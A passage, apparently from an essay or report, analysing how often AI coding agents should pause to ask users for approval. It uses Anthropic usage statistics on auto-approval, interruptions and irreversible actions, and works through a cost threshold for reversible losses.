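Some users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They were still supervising, but an interruption helps only if the user is present and notices the problem before the action finishes.

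An agent that asks for fewer approvals will still interrupt for other reasons. When Claude Code itself stopped to consult the user, 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 12% were to get a login or other access, and only 11% were for approval. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Suppressing all these questions would save the user some time but lead to more work that the user didn't want.

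An agent has less reason to ask about an action the user can undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt once every 125 actions on average. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification, and about half the actions were software work, where changes are often easy to undo. An agent that mainly sends messages and buys things would have to ask far more often.

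Undoing also works only if someone notices the mistake. Suppose h is 66% and a user can reverse a $500 loss at a cost of $5. If the user always notices in time, the threshold for asking rises from 0.15% to 15%. If the user notices only half the time, the average loss is about $250 and the threshold rises only to 0.30%. A leaked file is worse still, because deleting the message does not remove the recipient's copy.
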